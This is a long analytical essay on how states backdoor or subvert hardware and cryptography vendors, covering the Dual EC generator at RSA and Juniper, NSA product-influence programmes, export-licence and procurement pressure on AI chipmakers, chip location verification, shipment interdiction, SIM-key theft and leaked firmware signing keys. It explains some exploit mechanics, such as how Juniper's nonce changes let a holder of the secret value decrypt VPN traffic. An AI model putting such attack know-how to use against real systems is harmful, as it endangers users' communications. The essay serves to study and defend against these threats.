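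Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy thought RSA was probably telling the truth about what it knew when it signed the contract, but found its conduct after 2007 harder to excuse. RSA's reliance on NIST explained why it kept Dual EC as an option, but NIST had never recommended a default, and RSA did not change its default until 2013.

If RSA's account is right, the NSA obtained the company's cooperation without telling it what it was cooperating with, and RSA would have seen a customer paying for a feature. This secrecy is a significant advantage of inducement over a legal order. A company that receives an order knows that the state wants something, and its lawyers have a document to challenge.

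### The NSA programme to influence commercial products

In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, Ball, Borger and colleagues described an effort that combined supercomputers, court orders and "behind-the-scenes persuasion". The New York Times added that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC.

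NSA's *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), one of the leaked documents, requests $254.9 million for fiscal year 2013 for a project that worked with American and foreign technology companies to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" the designs of their products. (SIGINT is signals intelligence, the interception of communications.) The project's aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems, influencing standards for public-key technology, and exploiting "foreign trusted computing platforms". The last phrase suggests an interest in hardware that can attest to the software it runs, as processors with TEEs do, though the document names no product.

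Some of the evidence concerns chips directly. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-visited* (2016) restored a reference to "the two leading encryption chips" that the New York Times had removed from the NSA's budget, though the passage did not identify them. Computer Weekly's *New revelations from the Snowden archive surface* cited a doctoral thesis by the journalist Jacob Appelbaum, which said that NSA documents listed the American processor company Cavium as a successful example of a "SIGINT-enabled" supplier.

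Cavium's present owner, Marvell, denies that either company knowingly included a back door. It acknowledges that some of Cavium's software libraries contained Dual EC before 2014, as one of the four generators NIST recommended. The NSA's label might refer only to those libraries, or to something in the processors themselves. The label also doesn't show whether Cavium knew of a back door, since a company that implements a weak standard in good faith is useful to the agency too.

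NIST advised against using Dual EC as soon as the Snowden reports appeared. In April 2014, it announced that it had removed the generator from its draft guidance, after its own evaluation and because the public had lost confidence in the algorithm (NIST, 2014). NIST published the final revised standard in June 2015.

### How Juniper exposed the generator's raw output

Juniper Networks, a Californian maker of network equipment, sold NetScreen firewalls to banks, telephone companies and the US government. The firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between two places. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) worked out what went wrong by examining dozens of versions of the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS.

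Until 2008, ScreenOS used an older generator called X9.31. Version 6.2, which Juniper released that October, made five changes:

1. It added Dual EC to supply fresh seeds to X9.31, using a Q that Juniper had chosen itself.
2. It reseeded X9.31 every time a program asked for random numbers, where the old version had done so every 10,000 requests.
3. It made the reseeding routine and the main routine share a counter and a storage area. Reseeding set the counter to its final value, so the main routine stopped before it ran X9.31. It then returned the raw Dual EC output still in storage.
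4. It lengthened the nonce, a random number that a firewall sends unencrypted when it sets up a VPN connection, from 20 bytes to 32.
5. It began preparing nonces in advance, usually before the secret key for the same connection.

The first four changes allowed anyone who knew the d for Juniper's Q to decrypt some VPN traffic. A 20-byte nonce would have revealed too little of the output, whereas a 32-byte nonce contained the 30 bytes needed to find candidates for the generator's state and two more to pick the right one. The fifth change mattered because the attack can predict only output generated after the nonce. The firewall usually generated the nonce before the key, so an eavesdropper who knew d could recover a connection's key from a recording of that connection alone.

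The researchers confirmed this on a real Juniper firewall. They chose their own d, computed a matching Q, and installed firmware containing it. The firewall accepted the altered firmware because nobody had installed the certificate needed to check its signature. They then set up three kinds of VPN connection, recorded the traffic, and decrypted each connection from its own packets. Decrypting one kind also required a shared password, which the researchers knew but a real attacker might have had to guess.

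Checkoway and colleagues believe Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes, but could not tell why from the firmware. Each change could pass for an ordinary engineering decision or mistake. The shared counter was so easy to overlook that several experienced researchers missed it while looking for a bug in that routine.

### The replacement of Q and its discovery

Sometime before August 2012, an intruder replaced Juniper's Q in the source code and changed the built-in self-test's expected answer. Juniper then distributed the altered software as official releases for more than three years. Checking signatures would not have protected customers because the altered software came through Juniper's own update channel.

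In 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS was safe because it used Juniper's own points and passed the output of Dual EC through X9.31. By then, ScreenOS contained the intruder's Q, and in the default configuration X9.31 never ran. Juniper found the unauthorised code during an internal review and announced it on 17 December 2015. It warned customers that they had no way to tell whether anyone had decrypted their traffic.

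The announcement also covered a hidden master password that gave access to the firewalls. Juniper's first fix for the VPN flaw restored its original Q and left Dual EC in place. In January 2016, after journalists had reported the researchers' findings, Juniper promised to remove it.

In June 2020 three senators and 13 members of the House asked Juniper why it had adopted Dual EC and who had changed the key, according to *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Juniper replied in July that it believed an unnamed nation was behind the intrusion, but that it had never investigated why it had installed Dual EC. Reuters reported in *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020) that Juniper had told a researcher in 2016 that Dual EC was a "customer requirement".

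Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) identified the customer as the Defense Department, citing a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees. They said the department had made some future contracts depend on Dual EC. Juniper's engineers knew that some experts suspected a back door, and some of the engineers were uneasy, but NIST had approved the generator and the customer was large. The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

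Bloomberg also attributed the swap to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. According to these sources, the intruders stole the source code from an engineer's computer, then altered it on a server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper had noticed break-ins in 2012 and 2014 but mistook both for attempts to steal trade secrets. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence, and none of the underlying evidence is public.

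Juniper used its own Q, so knowing the d for the NSA's Q would not have compromised its firewalls. The agency would have needed the d for Juniper's Q, and nobody outside the company knows how Juniper generated that point or whether anyone kept the matching d. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the Pentagon bought a back door for the NSA. But the Pentagon's requirement is also hard to explain as an effort to meet federal standards, because Juniper never sought federal certification for Dual EC.

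The NSA might have answered some of these questions. It told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the Juniper case and others. By 2020, Wyden's spokesman told Reuters, the agency said it "cannot locate this document".

### Testing the NOBUS argument

Buchanan, an academic who studies cybersecurity, describes NOBUS as a way of spying on foreign communications while protecting American ones, using methods that only the United States has. The NSA's budget request made the same assumption, describing products that the agency could exploit although, for consumers and other adversaries, their "security remains intact". To justify a planted weakness, the argument needs four premises:

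- Exploiting the weakness requires a secret that outsiders cannot work out.
- The agency can keep that secret.
- Nobody else can replace the secret with their own.
- If something goes wrong, the agency will find out soon enough to limit the damage.

As far as is publicly known, outsiders cannot work out the secret d, because calculating it from P and Q would require breaking elliptic curve cryptography in general. The researchers who demonstrated the attacks could not find d for the existing points, so they had to install their own.

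There is also no sign that the NSA has lost a secret value d. But the public has to trust the agency to keep such values secret, and the Snowden leak shows that it has lost other secrets.

The Juniper intruders replaced the constant Q in Dual_EC with one whose secret value they presumably knew, so they did not need to steal or calculate the secret for Juniper's own Q. The change was tiny because Juniper had already built the rest of the mechanism in 2008. In an ordinary product, an attacker would have had to add a whole mechanism for leaking keys, which someone would have been more likely to notice. The new output looked as random as the old, so Juniper could not have detected the change by measuring the output.

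Dual EC made the Juniper break-in much more valuable to the intruders, though it did not let them in. A defender of NOBUS could reply that an intruder who can edit a company's source code can plant almost anything. The master password supports this, since it was cruder than the new Q and also survived until 2015. But logging in to a firewall with the password could leave a record, whereas the new Q let the intruders silently decrypt traffic from anywhere along the cable.

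No one detected the problem in time. Juniper reported both break-ins to the FBI and to the Pentagon, a major customer for the firewalls, but understated their importance because it had misunderstood them. If the NSA had been decrypting traffic with the d for Juniper's original Q, it would have lost access to every firewall that received the update. Either the NSA was not using that d or it did not warn Juniper effectively, but both explanations are speculative.

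The NSA seems to have accepted part of this criticism. Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that the agency must now weigh the possible consequences before it seeks a back door, and arrange for some kind of warning if an adversary discovers and manipulates it. A warning addresses late detection but does not stop anyone from replacing the secret. The NSA has refused to give Wyden's staff even an outline of the rules. A commission appointed by President Obama recommended that the government never weaken commercial products, but the White House did not publicly adopt this advice. Secret contracts for special access also remained outside the White House's formal review process.

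### What the case implies for generators inside chips

A processor's random number generator also combines a source of physical noise with an algorithm that stretches it. Unlike the accidental flaw in ROCA, a deliberate weakness in that algorithm could leave no pattern. The simplest version would ignore the noise and encrypt a counter with a key that the state also had. However, anyone who took the chip apart and found the key could also predict its output. A design like Dual EC avoids this problem because the chip contains only P and Q, so even a perfect copy of its circuits would not reveal d.

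Dual EC would still look suspicious in a chip. Checkoway and colleagues measured it as about 125 times slower than X9.31, and an elliptic curve calculation is unusual in a circuit that needs to produce random numbers quickly. A chip designer would have to explain to colleagues why it was there.

The risk that someone will swap the constants depends on where the chip stores them. If they are part of the silicon, neither an intruder nor the vendor can change them after manufacture, even to fix a bad value. If they are in firmware or microcode, the vendor can replace a suspect value with an update, but so can anyone who obtains the vendor's signature or gets into its build system. A state that wanted to target only one server would prefer constants stored in firmware or microcode.

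In the single-server case, if the same generator produced both the TEE's private key and nonces that the server sent unencrypted, a government that knew d could record a nonce, calculate the generator's state, and predict the key. Most software makes this harder by mixing the processor's random numbers with other sources and hashing the result. But a TEE has fewer independent sources, because many of the usual ones reach it through the cloud operator. Checkoway and colleagues recommend hashing random output before revealing any of it, or using separate generators for public nonces and secret keys.

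Juniper thought it had such a safeguard. A laboratory had certified ScreenOS on the basis that it used X9.31, without noticing that X9.31 never ran. A chipmaker's customer should therefore want evidence that the mixing step runs and an explanation of where any fixed constants came from.

A contract is a better way to get a vendor to adopt a weak generator than to get it to sign malicious firmware. The requests to RSA and Juniper looked like ordinary business, and employees who had doubts could point to an official standard. Firmware that copies one customer's memory could not pass as a standard feature, so a chipmaker asked to sign it would know it was malicious.

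A state can also divide a request into parts that look harmless. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal, with Defense Department funding, to let TLS connections send longer public random values. The stated reason was "cryptographic parity", a phrase that Bernstein and colleagues say cryptographers rarely use and the proposal never defined. The internet's standards body never adopted the proposal, but BSAFE included the feature as an option. On a connection that used Dual EC, the longer values would have cut an attack from about 2^31 steps to 2^15, but an engineer asked only to add them would have had little reason to refuse.

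## Export controls, state shareholdings and required functions in AI chips

The US government can put far more money at risk for a chipmaker than the NSA reportedly paid RSA, because it decides which chips the company may export, buys large amounts of computing equipment and, in Intel's case, owns part of the company. None of these powers lets an official order a company to sign malicious firmware, but they can make refusing such a request expensive. Congress is also close to passing a law on tracking exported AI chips, and the law might require the chips to help verify their own location.

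### Export licences

The Commerce Department can forbid a company to export a product without a licence. It often does this by publishing a rule, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter. The company then needs a licence immediately, with no public consultation, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Just Security, the government does not publish these letters. A company would struggle to challenge one, because the export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual procedure for judicial review.

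In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplies it could no longer use. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. President Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated him down to 15%. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

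In December 2025 Trump offered to allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% payment. The following month, the government gave this payment a firmer legal basis by making it a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to another country. It also required an American laboratory to test the chips before they went to China. The stated purpose was to confirm their performance, but a Chinese buyer might reasonably object to the chips passing through an American laboratory. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government still considered H200 licences case by case but that Nvidia had stopped selling the chip in China.

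The government thus used a licence to obtain money it had no clear legal right to demand. It could try to obtain technical help in the same way, by attaching a condition to a licence or hinting to the company that helping would speed up its application. The law keeps licence applications confidential, so customers might not find out about the condition or the hint.

### How fast an export order can act

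The government can use these powers quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

About two weeks later, according to Tech Policy Press, a second letter allowed listed partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says a de facto licensing system for AI models has since developed under a framework that the administration has not published.

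The legal basis for the June letter was uncertain. Rozenshtein thought it plausible, but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, the export rules were a strained fit. These doubts gave Anthropic no immediate help when the letter arrived. A chipmaker would have weaker grounds to object, because the rules plainly cover the physical goods it ships.

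However, export controls, including the letter to Anthropic, prohibit actions rather than require them, so the government could use them to get a signature only by threatening to block sales. The Anthropic dispute may have followed a similar course. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and used export controls after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. Whichever account is fairer, a chipmaker considering an informal request would know that refusing could lead to export controls.

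Anthropic also told the public about the letter. If the government threatened a chipmaker in this way to get secret help, the chipmaker might also go public.

### Government purchasing and the Intel stake

The government can also use its position as a customer to punish a company. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it had never before applied to an American company.

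In September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The ruling should worry chipmakers, because their signing keys give them a similar ability to influence the processors they sell. An official could use the same argument against a company that refused to use its keys as the government wished.

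In August 2025 Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares to the US government at $20.47 each, which gave the government about 10% of the company. The government paid with $8.9 billion that Intel was already due to receive, including $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government also received the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%.

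The government's stake in Intel gives it little formal control. It has no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Even a shareholder with a board seat could not lawfully tell an engineer in the signing room what to sign.

The government's informal influence is harder to measure. Two weeks before the share deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Trump praised Tan after they met, and the deal followed. An executive with that experience might take a later White House request seriously, whatever the contract says about voting.

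The government's stake in Intel is public, unlike the ownership of Crypto AG. Intel warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could hurt its business abroad, where it made 76% of its revenue in the previous year.

### What the Defense Production Act could require

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to letting the government compel technical work. Under the Act, the President can make a company accept contracts that the President considers necessary for national defence and fulfil them before other work. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

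The Act plainly lets the government require a chipmaker to sell it processors ahead of other customers. It is much less clear whether the government could use the Act to require malicious firmware. It could cite the Act's definition of materials, which includes "technical information or services ancillary to the use" of products. A processor can't be used without firmware, and the chipmaker can sign that firmware.

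The chipmaker could cite Commerce Department regulations that normally let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Chipmakers routinely sign firmware, but they do not offer firmware that spies on a customer. Commerce can direct a supplier to accept an order anyway, so the chipmaker could lose this protection. A court would then have to decide whether a law about industrial production lets the government require a company to create a product it has never sold.

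Another part of the Act lets the government collect information from companies. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that made AI developers report on their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Using this power to take a signing key would be a considerable stretch. A key is literally information, but the power exists to help the government administer the Act and study industry.

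In the single-server case, the Act would not authorise anyone to read the AI company's weights, so the government would still need a warrant or a surveillance order. But the Act protects a company from damages for complying with an order, so a chipmaker that signed the firmware under a valid order could use that protection as a defence if the AI company sued.

No public evidence shows that American officials have used the Act, an export licence or the Intel shares to make a vendor sign malicious code, weaken key generation or surrender keys. In the documented cases, they wanted money, shares, different contract terms or the withdrawal of a product.

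### The Chip Security Act

Congress wants a technical function for a different purpose, to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would have given exporters 180 days to equip covered chips with a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have had to report chips that were in the wrong place or had been tampered with. Stronger measures might have followed later.

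The current draft is more flexible. It would allow facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Faisal similarly describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. If Congress keeps this wording, an exporter might be able to comply without changing the chip, depending largely on what the Commerce Department then required.

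The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December. Faisal writes that this was the last approval the sponsors needed. Negotiators had not released the final defence bill by 4 December, so the act was not yet law.

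Two related bills would join it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, passed the Senate separately in May, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). It would pay whistleblowers who report smuggling and would not require any new function in chips.

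### How a chip could prove where it is

The most demanding option in the Chip Security Act uses the time a signal takes to travel.

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key held in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server verifies the signature using the manufacturer's certificate and records how long the reply took.
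4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of t milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 100 × t kilometres away.
5. Servers in other places repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of the resulting circles.

A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, because the chip would have to answer before the question could reach it. A smuggler who extracted the chip's key, as TEE.fail did with an Intel server's key, could put it in another computer in a permitted country and have that computer answer instead.

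*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks of this kind are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A delay of only about a third of a millisecond, which ordinary network equipment can easily add, produces an error of that size. The method cannot tell neighbouring data centres apart or show who is renting a chip.

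On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to US auditors. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain what would happen to a company that declined.

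### An open function compared with a hidden one

Customers know about a documented location check, unlike a backdoor, and researchers can test it. Customers who object to it can buy another product if a suitable one is available. The check also needs very little access. The chip has to sign a random number, much as it already signs attestation reports, but it does not have to reveal customer data or obey a shutdown command.

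Documentation does not guarantee that the chip does only what the documents describe, as Juniper's customers learned from the safeguard that never ran.

An honest location check could also help a state in less obvious ways. A location service keeps a list of where each chip is, and that list would help a state narrow down its target in the single-server case. Running the service could also weaken a chipmaker's argument that it only sells products and so is not an electronic communication service provider (ECSP) under American surveillance law.

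### China's accusation and Nvidia's denial

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security problems in the H20 chip, shortly after the US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell it in China again. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". The regulator asked Nvidia to explain and to supply documents, but published no technical evidence. American politicians and researchers had been discussing such functions publicly, and the regulator may have treated proposals for future chips as descriptions of existing ones.

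Nvidia denied the accusation in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Its statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argued against American proposals for built-in controls. Nvidia wrote that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

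Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the NSA promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls while the government kept a copy of each chip's key. Researchers found serious flaws in it, as Nvidia says. The best-known flaw let users encrypt their calls while evading the government's access. It supports the argument that built-in controls fail, but it would have harmed the government rather than users.

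Nvidia's argument is strong against a remote shutdown function, since anyone who stole the means to trigger it could disable many computers at once. It is weaker against a location check that only signs a random number. Nvidia's customers already depend on a single point of failure, because whoever controls Nvidia's signing keys can approve new firmware for its chips. Even if Nvidia's denial that its chips contain a kill switch is true, the company could still sign firmware that adds one.

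The statement also distinguished hardware controls from optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence fitted the latter description when it was optional, but fits it less well now that Nvidia will require it for some customers.

The dispute continued after the denial, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. By late 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has commercial reasons to favour its own chipmakers, so its distrust of Nvidia is poor evidence of a backdoor. Still, a government that buys chips from a company subject to another country's laws may worry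 about a backdoor without having found one.

### The case for verification on the chip

Supporters of location checks point to smuggling. Huang told senators on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The House committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the contest with China as an AI arms race. A government that learns where a chip has gone can investigate the seller and refuse the next licence.

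They also argue that verification does not require a backdoor. Aarne, Fist and Withers made this case in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They proposed building on security features that chips already have, without secretly monitoring users. The argument seems correct for location checks. It would be less convincing if Commerce later required chips to stop working outside approved countries, since that would amount to a kill switch.

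The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the remark. Fleet Intelligence suggests that some form of checking is feasible, though Nvidia supports attestation only on its newer GPUs.

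### Whether fear of exposure would make a vendor refuse

People often argue that no chipmaker would cooperate with government compulsion, because exposure would ruin it. This argument is somewhat persuasive. Suspicion alone contributed to Nvidia's troubles in China, and Intel makes most of its money from foreign customers who could object to American influence. Apple withdrew a security feature from the United Kingdom rather than build a way around it.

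But a vendor has to consider both the cost of exposure and its likelihood. Suppose exposure would cost a chipmaker $100 billion and its managers put the chance of exposure at 1%. Their expected loss is $1 billion, less than the $4.5 billion that Nvidia lost over the H20 licence. The exposure figures are only illustrative, and managers may also refuse on principle. The example still shows why a vendor might agree to supply firmware for a single server, which few people would ever see, but refuse to weaken every chip.

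Exposure may also do less damage than the argument assumes. Crypto AG kept selling machines for more than 20 years after former employees accused it of rigging them. A cloud company that stopped trusting AMD, Intel or Nvidia would have few other suppliers, and most of them would be subject to the same government. Fear of exposure also cannot deter a vendor that does not understand what it is agreeing to, as RSA says happened with Dual_EC_DRBG.

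The compliance programme Nvidia announced in November includes a new national security team with former government staff, who will deal with the intelligence agencies. The team brings Nvidia into closer contact with officials who might ask for secret help, and gives them a discreet way to approach the company. A company trying to stop smuggling has good reason to hire such staff, and their appointment is not evidence of subversion.

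The government also has reasons to hold back. Exposure would hurt exports it wants to promote and reduce the value of its Intel shares. The government would probably save a secret request for something it wanted badly, and might then prefer a legal order to commercial pressure. An order would suit the vendor too, since a company caught complying could tell customers it had no choice.

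## Theft, interception and tampering without the vendor's consent

A state that orders, pays or owns a chipmaker has to involve some of its employees, who may object, talk to journalists or, like Crypto AG's engineers, repair the deliberate weakness. The state can avoid involving employees by stealing the vendor's keys or altering its products after they leave the factory. The vendor then has no demand to challenge in court, and the method works even in countries whose governments would refuse to help. The main disadvantages are that the operation may fail or the victim may discover it.

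A vendor whose keys are stolen can truthfully deny helping. In February 2015, The Intercept (2015) asked Paul Beverly, an executive at the SIM-card maker Gemalto, whether the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ, had ever requested the company's keys. "To the best of my knowledge, no," he replied. Leaked documents suggested that the agencies had been taking such keys without asking. Beverly was probably being honest, but customers could not learn from his answer whether their keys were safe.

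### Equipment altered on its way to the customer

The internal NSA memo *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (June 2010) describes how the agency tampered with equipment in transit. It intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network devices and diverted them to a secret location, where staff installed "beacon implants", repackaged the devices and sent them on to the buyers. One implant contacted the NSA after several months, and the agency used the connection to exploit the device further and survey the network around it. The head of the unit responsible for gaining access to targets wrote the memo and called these operations some of the most productive of their kind.

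The memo became public in 2014 in a book by the journalist Glenn Greenwald. One of the memo's photographs shows a box with the name and logo of Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, according to Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA*. Cisco complained to the President. In its *Customer Recommendations*, Cisco noted that the document didn't identify a specific product, a technique or a new vulnerability, so the company had nothing to repair.

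The memo is good evidence that the NSA did this, since the agency wrote it for its own staff, but it doesn't give the number of shipments or describe an attack on a TEE. A similar operation could hide a device like the one in the TEE.fail research between a server's processor and its memory. The chips would still be genuine, so the attestation report would look normal.

To alter just one server, the state would have to know, before the cloud provider received the machine, that the AI company was going to use it. Altering a whole delivery would avoid that problem but give the provider's technicians more chances to find an implant. An AI company that buys its own servers would be an easier target.

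### The theft of SIM-card keys

Each SIM card contains a secret key that the phone and the mobile network use to set up encryption. The operator needs a copy of each key, so the SIM maker sends it a file of keys with each batch of cards. GCHQ's *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010) describes how the agency collected these files in transit.

GCHQ's analysts searched intercepted email and file transfers for the term "Ki", the name of the key, close to "IMSI", the number that identifies a subscriber. The senders often used encryption that GCHQ could break, and occasionally used none. The agency automated the search and tested it over six two-week periods in early 2010. The first period produced 7,802 keys. In a later one, six email addresses yielded 85,000, according to The Intercept. The method produced nothing from Pakistani networks, apparently because the files were properly encrypted. Gemalto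 later confirmed that it had used a secure system to exchange keys with Pakistani operators.

The evidence that GCHQ also broke into Gemalto itself is weaker. GCHQ reported in a slide that it had planted malware on several of the company's computers, and wrote "we believe we have their entire network". The slide is evidence that GCHQ had access to the network, but not that it copied keys from the systems where Gemalto made them.

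Gemalto's security team at first found no trace of an intrusion. Six days after the report, Gemalto (2015) concluded that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". It linked the operation to two attacks it had noticed in 2010 but had been unable to attribute. In June somebody had tried to spy on the office network at a French site, and in July somebody had sent an operator emails with a malicious attachment, faked to look as if they came from Gemalto addresses. Gemalto said the intruders had reached only its office networks, which did not hold SIM keys, and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It also found errors in the leaked documents, which listed Gemalto factories in countries where it had none.

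Gemalto pointed out that SIM suppliers accounted for only 38 of the 1,719 links to key traffic in GCHQ's report, or about 2%. But GCHQ counted how often each type of organisation appeared alongside the keys, and warned that a high score for an email address did not necessarily mean more keys. The figure covers intercepted messages, so it does not measure what, if anything, GCHQ took from inside Gemalto's network.

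In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015), Ronald Prins of the Dutch security company Fox-IT said that a true forensic investigation of such a complex system was impossible in six days. The cryptographer Matthew Green rejected Gemalto's claim that stolen keys would expose only older 2G networks, because no encryption "stands up to key theft". Gemalto had cited additional protections in newer networks, but these would help only if the agencies had not also obtained the secrets behind them. Gemalto's chief executive ruled out suing, partly because the company's conclusions would be difficult to prove legally.

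A chipmaker can guard a firmware signing key more easily than Gemalto could guard SIM keys, because nobody outside the company needs a copy. The device secrets that Intel stores are more like SIM keys, because there is one for every processor. The alternative attestation keys that AMD supplies to cloud providers are also like SIM keys, because they have to be sent from one company to another. A thief who obtained these secrets or keys could forge attestation reports as effectively as a state that the vendor had handed them to.

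### What leaked firmware keys could sign

Leaks of firmware signing keys are easier to study because the keys became public. In April 2023 a ransomware gang called Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and released 1.5 terabytes of its data. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) counted 32 private keys of three types in the leaked data.

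The most important leaked keys were for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks a computer's startup firmware. *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), an analysis by Binarly, the security company where both researchers work, explains how the check works. The computer maker permanently burns a hash of its public key into the chipset. That key authenticates a second key, which is used to sign a description of the startup code, including the code's hash. Someone with the private keys can sign altered firmware that the hardware will accept.

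| Leaked key | What it could sign | What limited its use |
|---|---|---|
| Four Boot Guard keys | Altered startup firmware for 116 MSI devices | The attacker still had to write the firmware to the machine's storage |
| 27 image signing keys | Firmware images for 57 MSI products | Boot Guard uses different keys, so these could not satisfy its check |
| One Intel OEM key | Startup policy, power management and sensor firmware for some Intel platforms, and permission to debug the machine over USB | It affected 14 devices from several makers, may date from before production, and could not unlock the debugging mode reserved for Intel |

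None of these keys could sign Intel's microcode or certify an attestation key. According to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*, Intel said that computer makers generate their own Boot Guard keys and that these "are not Intel signing keys". In the single-server case, the leaked keys would give a cloud operator little new power, because the operator can already install startup firmware.

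Intel's keys have not always been so clearly separate from other companies' keys. A 2022 leak of firmware for Lenovo computers included a key that Binarly believed was used to sign Intel's own firmware for a sensor component. It also included Boot Guard keys that both Intel and Supermicro devices used, so Binarly suspected that Intel might be generating keys for some manufacturers.

Clevo, which makes laptops for other brands, exposed two Boot Guard private keys by including them in a firmware update package that anyone could download. CERT/CC warned in *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) that an attacker who could write to a machine's flash memory, physically or through a privileged update tool, could install malicious firmware that Boot Guard would trust.

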